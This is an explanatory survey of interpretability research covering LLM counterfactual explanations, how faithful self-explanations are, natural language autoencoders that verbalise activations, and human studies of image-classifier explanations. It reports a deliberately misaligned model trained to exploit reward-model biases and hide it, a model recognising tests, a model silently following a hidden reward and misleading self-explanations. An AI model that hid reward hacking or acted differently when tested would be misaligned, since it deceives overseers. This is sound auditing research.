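*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) returns to using the classifier during the search. A language model writes a counterfactual and the classifier labels it. If the label has not changed, the language model receives feedback and revises its draft. The process stops as soon as the label changes. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most affected its decision, or the language model's written criticism of the draft.

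The table shows the share of a BERT classifier's labels that one language model, OLMo2-7B, flipped. In the last two rows, the classifier classifies the logical relation between two sentences, and the language model is allowed to edit only one of them.

| Data | One attempt with FIZLE | Repeated attempts, no feedback | Repeated attempts, own criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 58.5% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
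| News topics | 30.8% | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| Logic, first sentence edited | 30.5% | 50.8% | 63.8% |
| Logic, second sentence edited | 40.4% | 77.8% | 77.0% |

Most of the improvement came without any feedback. Repeated attempts, each followed by a check, probably explain most of the gap between FIZLE and iFlip, though their different prompts may explain some of it. The content of the feedback often mattered little. Pointing the language model to the most important words raised the flip rate by only about 1 per cent over pointing it to the least important ones, although it took fewer edits. Wang and colleagues found that the language models often rephrased whole sentences instead of changing only the listed words.

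The extra flips also required larger changes. When a larger model, Qwen3-32B, edited news articles, the average similarity to the original was 0.86 with FIZLE but 0.54 with iFlip and written criticism. Three people rated how complete, satisfying and realistic the explanations were for ten news examples, and strongly preferred iFlip's counterfactuals to those of two single-attempt methods. They did not have to predict the classifier's behaviour from the explanations.

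### Asking a model to explain itself

A language model can also classify a text and then write a counterfactual when the user asks for one. This removes the need for a second model, but the counterfactual is only as reliable as the model's predictions of its own behaviour.

Usually, no one can tell whether a text counterfactual is minimal, because no one can try every possible sentence. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this by using tables small enough to try every input. In their income data, a person has an age from 17 to 96 and one of 24 levels of education, which gives 80 × 24 = 1,920 possible people. A template turned each combination into a written description, and the model predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000. With all 1,920 predictions, a program can find the nearest person who gets the opposite answer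 for any starting person. The researchers built similar tables for house prices, with 1,600 inputs, and heart disease, with 1,936.

Next, they showed each model one of its own predictions and asked how the input would have to differ for the model to predict the opposite. One prompt asked for any counterfactual and the other for the smallest possible change. They tested the reply in a new conversation so that the earlier prediction could not influence the result.

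They measured the size of a change, or its distance, by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results. If a 30-year-old's age increases by eight years and their education stays the same, the result is 8 ÷ 79, or about 0.10, for age and 0 for education, so the distance is about 0.05. If that was the smallest change that worked and the model's change had a distance of 0.21, the excess would be 0.16.

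| Prompt | Valid on income data, average of seven models | Exactly minimal, all models and data | o3's average excess on income, houses and heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any counterfactual | 97.1% | 2.9% | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 |
| Smallest change | 36.3% | 14.9% | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

The first prompt produced changes so large that they were almost certain to be valid. When o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46 per cent of its answers were the largest house in the table, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such an answer is valid, but a seller would not learn from it whether one more bathroom would have been enough.

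Some loss of validity under the second prompt is unavoidable, because an answer aimed exactly at the boundary fails if it falls slightly short. But a model with a rough, unbiased estimate of the boundary should still succeed about half the time. The average success rate on income data was 36.3 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B succeeded only 15 per cent of the time on house prices. Mayne and colleagues found that the models' changes tended to be too small. The results were similar with other distance measures and with 20 wordings of each prompt.

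An unstable boundary does not explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4 per cent of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic does not explain them either, at least for the reasoning models. Given four houses, o3 correctly picked the one nearest to a fifth in all 1,000 trials.

The models seem instead to have trouble predicting their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning transcripts and found no explicit attempt to work out what it would answer. The model often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised the validity of its counterfactuals on house prices only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in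 a separate conversation.

Training could supply such a reward. *Macro* (2026) scores a language model's candidate counterfactuals on whether they change the label, by how wide a margin, and with how few edits, then trains the model on the ranking. Another remedy is to let the model test its counterfactuals. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models largely fail to predict what they would have decided in other circumstances, and lets them query a separate copy of themselves. The model can then run the same kind of query as an ordinary counterfactual search, so it no longer needs to know its own decision boundary.

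### Better results on reviews than on medical cases

Language models may be better at finding changes that alter their own answers in text than in tables of numbers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models for minimal edits that would change their own answers on film reviews and on short texts in which one sentence might imply another. With the basic prompt, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its answer on only 3 per cent of reviews, while the largest Llama model's edits did so on 82 per cent. The largest Qwen model reached 94 per cent. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points on average, and most edits stayed close to the original text.

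These results are more encouraging than the income data, but they do not contradict them. A model can flip a review from negative to positive by replacing criticism with praise, without estimating how much praise is needed. In one example from the paper, "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This does not show whether changing "dull" alone would have been enough. For models of about 70 billion parameters, only about half of the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the answer.

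Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the decisive words before editing them. They report that this made the edits smaller and closer to human reasoning but lowered faithfulness, by which they mean the share of labels flipped. Their figures only partly support the claim about faithfulness. The largest Qwen model's flip rate on reviews fell from 94 to 83 per cent, but the average over all models and both tasks was 63 per cent with the list and 62 per cent with the basic prompt. On average, the list did worse only than a third set-up, which kept the original prediction in the conversation and reached 65 per cent.

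Medical questions were harder. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had six models alter exam cases so that a particular wrong option would become correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3 per cent) were valid. In one success, a model raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of heparin. In one failure, a model changed a patient with a bowel disease from a man to a woman and then gave the same answer as before. The test was strict, because the procedure chose the target option automatically and some options may be hard to reach with a small change. Language models alone judged plausibility, and no clinician checked their judgments.

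### Explanations that help another model predict

A model that cannot locate its own decision boundary may still explain its answers usefully. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the ordinary written explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. A second language model then predicted how the first would answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features. It made one prediction without the explanation and another with it.

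The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also reports better prediction on yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge.

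Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether the explanations help only because they contain sensible reasons that any competent model could give. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is small, though. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those from other families, so most of the benefit did not depend on self-knowledge.

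Depending on the model, between about 6 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men.

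## Can an autoencoder explain a language model's internal state in English?

A language model's explanation of its own answer may not reflect the processing that produced the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a method, developed at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that works from the model's internal state instead. The encoder is a language model that turns part of the target model's internal state into a short English text. The decoder is another language model that tries to rebuild that state from the text alone.

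The autoencoder describes one part of the state, called an activation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer outputs a list of thousands of numbers. This list is the activation, and later layers use it to predict what comes next.

The method needs access to the model's activations, so outsiders who can only query a closed model cannot use it. Its output is also a description, not a counterfactual. Testing a counterfactual requires editing the description, turning the edited text back into an activation and checking whether the model behaves differently.

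### From numbers to words and back

Both halves of the autoencoder start as copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted in place of one token. It writes four or five short snippets. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the snippets and outputs a list of numbers as long as the original. Training tries to minimise

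loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's text and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The researchers first rescale every activation to a length of 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstruction was (0.8, 0.6). The squared error would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If that were the average error, and activations had an average squared distance of 0.4 from h̄, the FVE would be 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.4 = 0.8.

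Unmodified copies of the model do badly at this task. The verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would be using there to predict the next words. They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. But the summaries are Claude's guesses about what a model might be processing, and the researchers admit that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

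Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions. The verbalizer writes several for the same activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors earn higher rewards. Training therefore makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the ones with the smallest errors. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations more accurately from the new descriptions.

The loss does not require the text to be readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Training therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the warm-start verbalizer's choice of words, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the warm-start version gave two possible next words equal chances and the current version gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.37. It is 0 if the chances are unchanged.

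### Right about themes, often wrong about details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for three Claude models and reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The explanations became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

The most practical test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, reports that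 agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

That is a clear improvement, although most audits still failed. The agents did not find significantly more of the individual biases, and the autoencoder did not help when they could search the documents used in the first stage of training. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. Its mentions of reward-model biases may have come partly from that knowledge and not only from the activation. An auditor can still use these mentions as clues, but they are weaker evidence about what the model was processing at that moment.

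The explanations also contain many false details. One explanation, for a line of verse, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims were usually related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

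Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two signs that a claim may be true. True claims are more likely to recur in the explanations for neighbouring tokens, and deleting them tends to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Both patterns come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it, unlike claims about the model's reasoning.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

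The researchers tested one such claim by changing the model's internal state. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The explanation for the line break between the two lines already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. They tested this in three steps:

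1. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into activations, and the researchers subtracted the first from the second. The result is a direction, Δ, that represents the edit.
3. They added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break and let the model finish the couplet.

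The third step uses the formula

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting the two reconstructions cancels any error that they share.

At a strength of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation completely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

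Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations for one token of the system prompt and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Steering in a random direction had a weaker effect. The edit didn't name any number, so it could not have worked by making a particular word more likely. But the original behaviour depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

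### Identifying a state without explaining it

A good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation. Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this does not make the text a correct explanation. They imagine a description that links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is trying to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic words may be all the reconstructor needs to identify the state. The remark about bad news describes what the state does. Replacing that remark with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, not because the remark was false.

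*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can rule out an explanation that misleads human readers. For example, a verbalizer could write "mouse" whenever the activation represents a rabbit, and its reconstructor could learn to treat "mouse" as "rabbit". The reconstruction would be as good as if the verbalizer had written "rabbit", but a human reader would think the activation represented a mouse.

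Denamganaï describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which something similar happened in practice. They trained one autoencoder from the usual warm start and another from a warm start on implausible explanations. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68. A language model judged only 7.6 per cent of the first one's claims plausible, and only 0.7 per cent of the second one's. The FVE therefore barely reflected the difference in plausibility.

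The steering experiments answer part of this objection because they don't rely on the reconstruction score. Changing the state at the line break changed the rhyme, which is evidence that the state influences the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the evidence comes from the steering, not the reconstruction.

Even successful steering doesn't show what kind of state the model is in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the second experiment as evidence of a belief about which numbers earn a reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could also be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, either of which would respond to the edit in the same way.

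The steering result also doesn't prove that the original explanation was correct. The direction the researchers add carries the content of their edit, so it might push the model towards "mouse" even if the activation had contained no plan to write "rabbit". A useful control would be to make the same edit to an explanation known to be false and see whether the steering still works. Earlier research using other methods had already found that Haiku 3.5 plans rhymes ahead, which separately supports the explanation in this case.

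The problem is harder for states that nobody can observe independently. Anthropic reports that the explanations showed signs that Claude recognised a test on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations on claude.ai. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measure, and that steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing changed it as expected. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would probably behave the same way. The evidence therefore shows that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that it is a belief about being tested.

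Šekrst and Geld suggest using the edit-and-steer method as a routine check. An auditor would edit each clause about what a state does. If the reconstruction did not change, the score would not support the clause, and the auditor would mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction did change, the auditor could steer the model with the difference and see whether the model behaved as the clause predicts.

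### Testing the text with a different reconstructor

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) applied the first half of such a check to an autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in the explanations with false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2 per cent of the replacements made the reconstruction clearly worse. This figure is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it. The score therefore depended mostly on the explanation's general subject.

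Dingeto also looked for private codes, where the reconstructor relies on wording that is false. The test used small models trained on template stories and market scenes, so that every fact was known. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. An independent reconstructor that had not learned from the verbalizer's texts exposed them. In the parts of the text that carried codes, the original reconstructor depended on 53 to 89 per cent of the claims, while the independent one depended on 8 to 23 per cent. Both still depended on the true claims.

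Private codes seem to matter less in the released autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its parts or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly. Denamganaï tested whether reconstructors could use the explanations to tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. On Qwen's explanations, Gemma-3-12B's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own. Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage on Gemma's explanations, but only when the true account kept its original wording. Both autoencoders did poorly at this task even with their own reconstructors, so private codes cannot be the main reason for the poor results.

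Dingeto's remedy, called decodability supervision, is to change the model being explained. During training, simple linear readers are used to recover chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to recover. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, a new verbalizer correctly named words from the text 44 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent without the extra training. A separate linear reader, or probe, was better at judging claims than the verbalizer was at making them. Given one true and one false claim, the probe scored the true one higher about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without the extra training.

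This method helps only with the facts chosen in advance and, like counterfactual training, cannot explain a model that has already been trained. A fact can also be easy to recover without affecting what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

### Does the text only restate the prompt?

An activation contains a lot of information about the text the model has just read, so a verbalizer could produce a convincing explanation by summarising the prompt, without revealing anything about how the model processed it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised this concern about earlier verbalization methods. On some of the tests used to evaluate them, a language model that saw only the input text did as well or better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the same would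 probably be true of their own tests of informativeness.

Denamganaï measured how much the explanations help a reader. A language model judge had to pick the true account of a conversation over up to eight false versions, each with one or two details changed. Some false versions are easy to reject without any evidence, so the judge also did the task with an explanation from a different conversation. For Qwen, it scored 0.563 with the wrong explanation and 0.615 with the right one, which closes 12 per cent of the gap to a perfect score of 1. For Gemma, the right explanation closed about 25 per cent of the gap. A judge that read the conversation itself closed 92 to 100 per cent. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, which again suggests that they convey the subject but lose the details.

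An autoencoder is most useful for facts that the conversation does not reveal, since anyone who has the conversation can read it. Denamganaï tested whether explanations would reveal that a hint had caused a model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the same questions without it, which showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe, given one activation from an answer that the hint had caused and one from an answer that it had not, ranked them correctly 72 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Yet none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The test covered only one token per question, so explanations for other tokens might have mentioned it.

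In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and aim to restate the text. Their method reconstructs the source text from the activation and rewards correct names, numbers and answers to questions. It recovered up to 9.3 percentage points more details than the best earlier method they tested, and up to 17.1 points more of the general meaning. This should reduce invented details, but it improves the account of what the model read, not of what the model did with it.

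The best evidence that natural language autoencoders can reveal information that isn't in the prompt comes from models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever using it. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of four open models, each version with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as its secret word. The researchers gave the versions of each model identical prompts that contained none of the three words, and used the original model's verbalizer without retraining it. In the explanations, a version's own word appeared at 12 to 25 per cent of tokens, while another version's word appeared at no more than 2.8 per cent. A summary of the prompt would have been the same for all three versions, so the difference must have come from the activations.

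This result is compatible with the missing hints. A word that a model learns to hint at in every conversation may shape its activations as strongly as a theme does, while a hint's effect on one answer is a detail. The experiment shows that the explanations can reveal what a model has learned, but not that they correctly describe how the model uses it.

### Reusing an autoencoder on a changed model

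The secret-word experiment also suggests that an auditor does not need to train a new autoencoder for every version of a model. This would save a lot of computation, since the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for Gemma-3-27B. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured how well the original autoencoders reconstruct the activations of fine-tuned models. The table gives the average change in FVE for 20 secret-word versions of each model.

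| Original model | Prompts about the secret | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Only Llama's autoencoder became much worse, especially on prompts about the secret, which would matter most to an auditor. These versions had been only lightly fine-tuned. On a coding version of Qwen, which had trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, the original autoencoder was no longer usable.

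Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation for the same token and gave the difference to the verbalizer. Its output included the secret word for most of the models, often at tokens before the user's question. A few of these successes are weak evidence, because the verbalizer often mentioned "book" whatever the secret word was.

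The method did less well at finding broader changes. Three other versions of Qwen were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or text about extreme sports. Such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas too. An AI agent used the explanations to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and its answers averaged 2.67 out of 5. The best alternative, which analyses activation differences without training a verbalizer, scored 3.55. An agent that could only ask the models questions scored 1.80.

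Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the explanations usually began with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent therefore tended to take the genre as the main finding. The explanations' emphasis on genre probably came from the warm start, since the prompt for Claude's summaries listed genre among the features to look for.

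## Do generated explanations help people understand or audit a model?

Language models did most of the judging in the tests of natural language autoencoders. For image classifiers, researchers have shown generated explanations to people and measured what people gained from them.

People given an explanation may like it or trust the classifier more, predict the classifier's outputs better, or find its faults. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose a classifier detects collapsed lungs mainly from the chest tubes that doctors use to treat them. A radiologist could find its explanations convincing, and could predict most of its outputs because most collapsed lungs in the records have a tube beside them. But they might not realise that the classifier will miss a patient who has no tube yet.

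Whether people approve of a model is an especially poor indication of whether they have found its faults. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

Few studies have tested these explanations on people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a handful of user tests of counterfactuals for images, one of which had 26 participants. Later work has often tested whether the images look right instead. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), eye specialists could hardly tell counterfactual images of the retina from real ones. This is good evidence that the images are convincing, but it doesn't show that the specialists understood the classifier. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) similarly asked radiologists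 whether generated chest X-rays were clinically relevant. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026) leaves to future work whether clinicians find its images useful for auditing.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

One of the larger studies, *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2021), tested ABELE, which shows people example images decoded from an autoencoder's latent space. It surveyed 156 people, some with medical training. In each of ten questions, participants first sorted an unlabelled skin lesion into one of two classes, using two exemplars and two counterexemplars as a guide. They then saw another lesion with the classifier's label and rated their confidence in that label from 0 to 100, before and after seeing ABELE's explanation.

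Average confidence rose from 67.69 to 77.12. It rose most, by about 22 per cent, on the sixth question, for which the researchers had deliberately chosen a wrong label and misleading examples. Before seeing the explanation, participants had been unusually doubtful about this label, with an average confidence of 53.08, so the explanation reduced their justified doubt.

Medical experts were warier. Their confidence averaged 78.04 over the first five questions, fell to 56.19 on the sixth and recovered only to 63.95 on the last four. Nobody had told them that the sixth answer was wrong, so many probably noticed the error themselves. But the survey had only one wrong answer, so the effect of the error is hard to separate from the effect of that particular lesion.

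In the sorting task, participants chose the right class 82 per cent of the time, and those with medical training 91 per cent. No group sorted the lesions without ABELE, so these figures do not show how much the explanations helped. People can also do this task by picking the examples that look most like the lesion, without learning how the classifier works.

*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) used an autoencoder to turn a chest X-ray into a short animation in which the feature behind a classifier's finding gradually disappears. Two radiologists, one apparently a co-author, looked at 240 images in which the classifier had reported a disease or abnormality. Half of these reports were wrong. They rated their confidence in each report from 1 to 5, once with the animation and once with three kinds of heatmap that mark influential pixels.

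With the animation, confidence in the right answers was 0.15 points higher. Confidence in the wrong answers was also 0.04 points higher when it should have fallen, though this difference is small enough to be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues say this raises concerns about overconfidence, but they add that some of the labels used to mark the classifier wrong may have been mistaken.

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a shorter report on the same experiment, breaks the results down by type of finding. The animation did best on masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 points for right answers and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small implanted medical device, for a mass. Because the animation made the port shrink, the radiologists could see what the classifier had responded to. Chance may have contributed to the result for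 masses, since it was the best of six types.

One radiologist also suspected that the classifier was using chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs, the fault imagined above. For collapsed lungs, the highlighted areas hardly overlapped with the areas experts had marked, scoring between 0.01 and 0.03 out of 1. This fits the radiologist's suspicion but does not confirm it, because mistakes in the experts' markings would also lower the score. The example shows that an explanation can help someone suspect a fault even when average confidence ratings barely change.

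### Predicting the classifier's answer

*GANterfactual* (Mertes et al., 2022) tested whether people could predict what a classifier would do, which confidence ratings do not measure. Its 118 participants, only eight of whom reported any experience in health care, each saw 12 chest X-rays and predicted whether the classifier would call them pneumonia. A slider gradually changed each X-ray into its explanation. One group saw counterfactuals made by a generative adversarial network, another saw highlights from LIME, and the third saw highlights from LRP. After every prediction, participants learned the classifier's answer.

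The counterfactual group predicted more accurately than either of the other groups, by about one and a half standard deviations. They were also more satisfied with the explanations, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. They were more confident than the other groups only in the predictions they got right.

However, the counterfactuals may have revealed the answers, because a counterfactual always changes the image toward the opposite class. For example, if the slider made the lungs cloudier, the classifier must have labelled the original X-ray as healthy rather than pneumonia. A participant who worked this out could score well without being able to predict the classifier's answer for a new X-ray. The highlights didn't reveal the answer this way, because they marked similar areas for both classes. A better test would let people study some explained examples and then ask them to predict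 the classifier's answers for new images without explanations.

Participants also described what they thought the classifier relied on, a task the shortcut would not have helped with directly. The counterfactual group gave better descriptions than the other two and mentioned the cloudiness of the lungs more often. Some people in the other groups pointed to the abdomen, the spine or the armpits because these areas were highlighted.

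Mertes and colleagues marked cloudiness as the correct answer because the training images labelled as pneumonia were chosen for their cloudiness. They did not test whether the classifier relied on anything else. If it had partly used a clue near the abdomen, a participant who noticed and described it correctly would have lost marks. The result shows that people learned the intended difference between the two classes from the counterfactuals, which is probably but not certainly the difference the classifier used.

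People can also learn from counterfactuals made without a generator. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) replaces a region of one real photograph with a region from another, choosing both regions so that the swap pushes the classifier towards a different answer. People learning to distinguish bird species did better when they saw these explanations as well as ordinary training examples. However, the experiment measured how well people learned about birds, not how well they understood the classifier.

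### Finding planted biases

To test whether people can find a model's faults, researchers need to know what the faults are. Sixt and colleagues therefore created pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks and distinguished by the position of their legs. When the leg position was ambiguous, they made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. They also made the blocks rounder in clear cases of Stretchy. The classifier learned to use the legs, the colour and, to a lesser extent, the shape of the blocks. The background and the animal's posture had no consistent effect on its answers.

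The classifier was an invertible neural network, whose internal features can be turned back into an image exactly, so it could produce its own counterfactuals without a separate generator. One group of participants saw these counterfactuals as rows of pictures in which an animal gradually changed from one kind to the other. A second group saw 50 ordinary pictures arranged in columns by the classifier's score. A third group saw "concepts", sets of pictures with highlighted regions that an algorithm had linked to the classifier's answers.

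The researchers recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192. Each person judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table shows how often the first two groups were right.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Counterfactuals | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Colour | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
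| Background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All five | – | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. The concept group was right 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Counterfactuals helped most with colour, the bias that was hardest to find in ordinary pictures. Many people who saw ordinary pictures expected a relevant attribute to separate the two animals perfectly, so a few blue Stretchies convinced them that colour did not matter. A counterfactual avoids this problem by showing the same animal change colour as the score changes.

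However, the counterfactuals also led to more mistakes about the background. Its colour shifted slightly, by an average of 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one people mentioned the shift, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. An irrelevant detail can therefore mislead people even without a second model. A separate autoencoder or diffusion model might add larger irrelevant changes.

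There was some reason for the mistake, though. Changing only the background changed the classifier's answer for 2.6 per cent of pictures, not far below the 3.9 per cent for block shape. But the background pushed the score up or down at random, while shape tended to push it in one direction. This difference is lost when the only possible answers are "relevant" and "irrelevant".

### Dermatologists examine five classifiers

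The best case for generators comes from an audit of real classifiers. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, examined five that can be used to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were academic models called DeepDerm and ModelDerm, two were phone apps called Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, imitated the winner of a competition. The audit used ordinary clinical photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. It worked as follows:

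1. The researchers trained a separate generator for each classifier and each type of image, ten in all. They used a modified version of Progressive Exaggeration, the early method that shifts a classifier's score by a requested amount. For each original image, the generator made one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant.
2. They discarded pairs that did not get the intended labels and pairs in which either of two dermatologists saw visual flaws. To keep the comparison fair, they used an original image only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. The audit covered 92 clinical photographs and 100 dermoscopic images.
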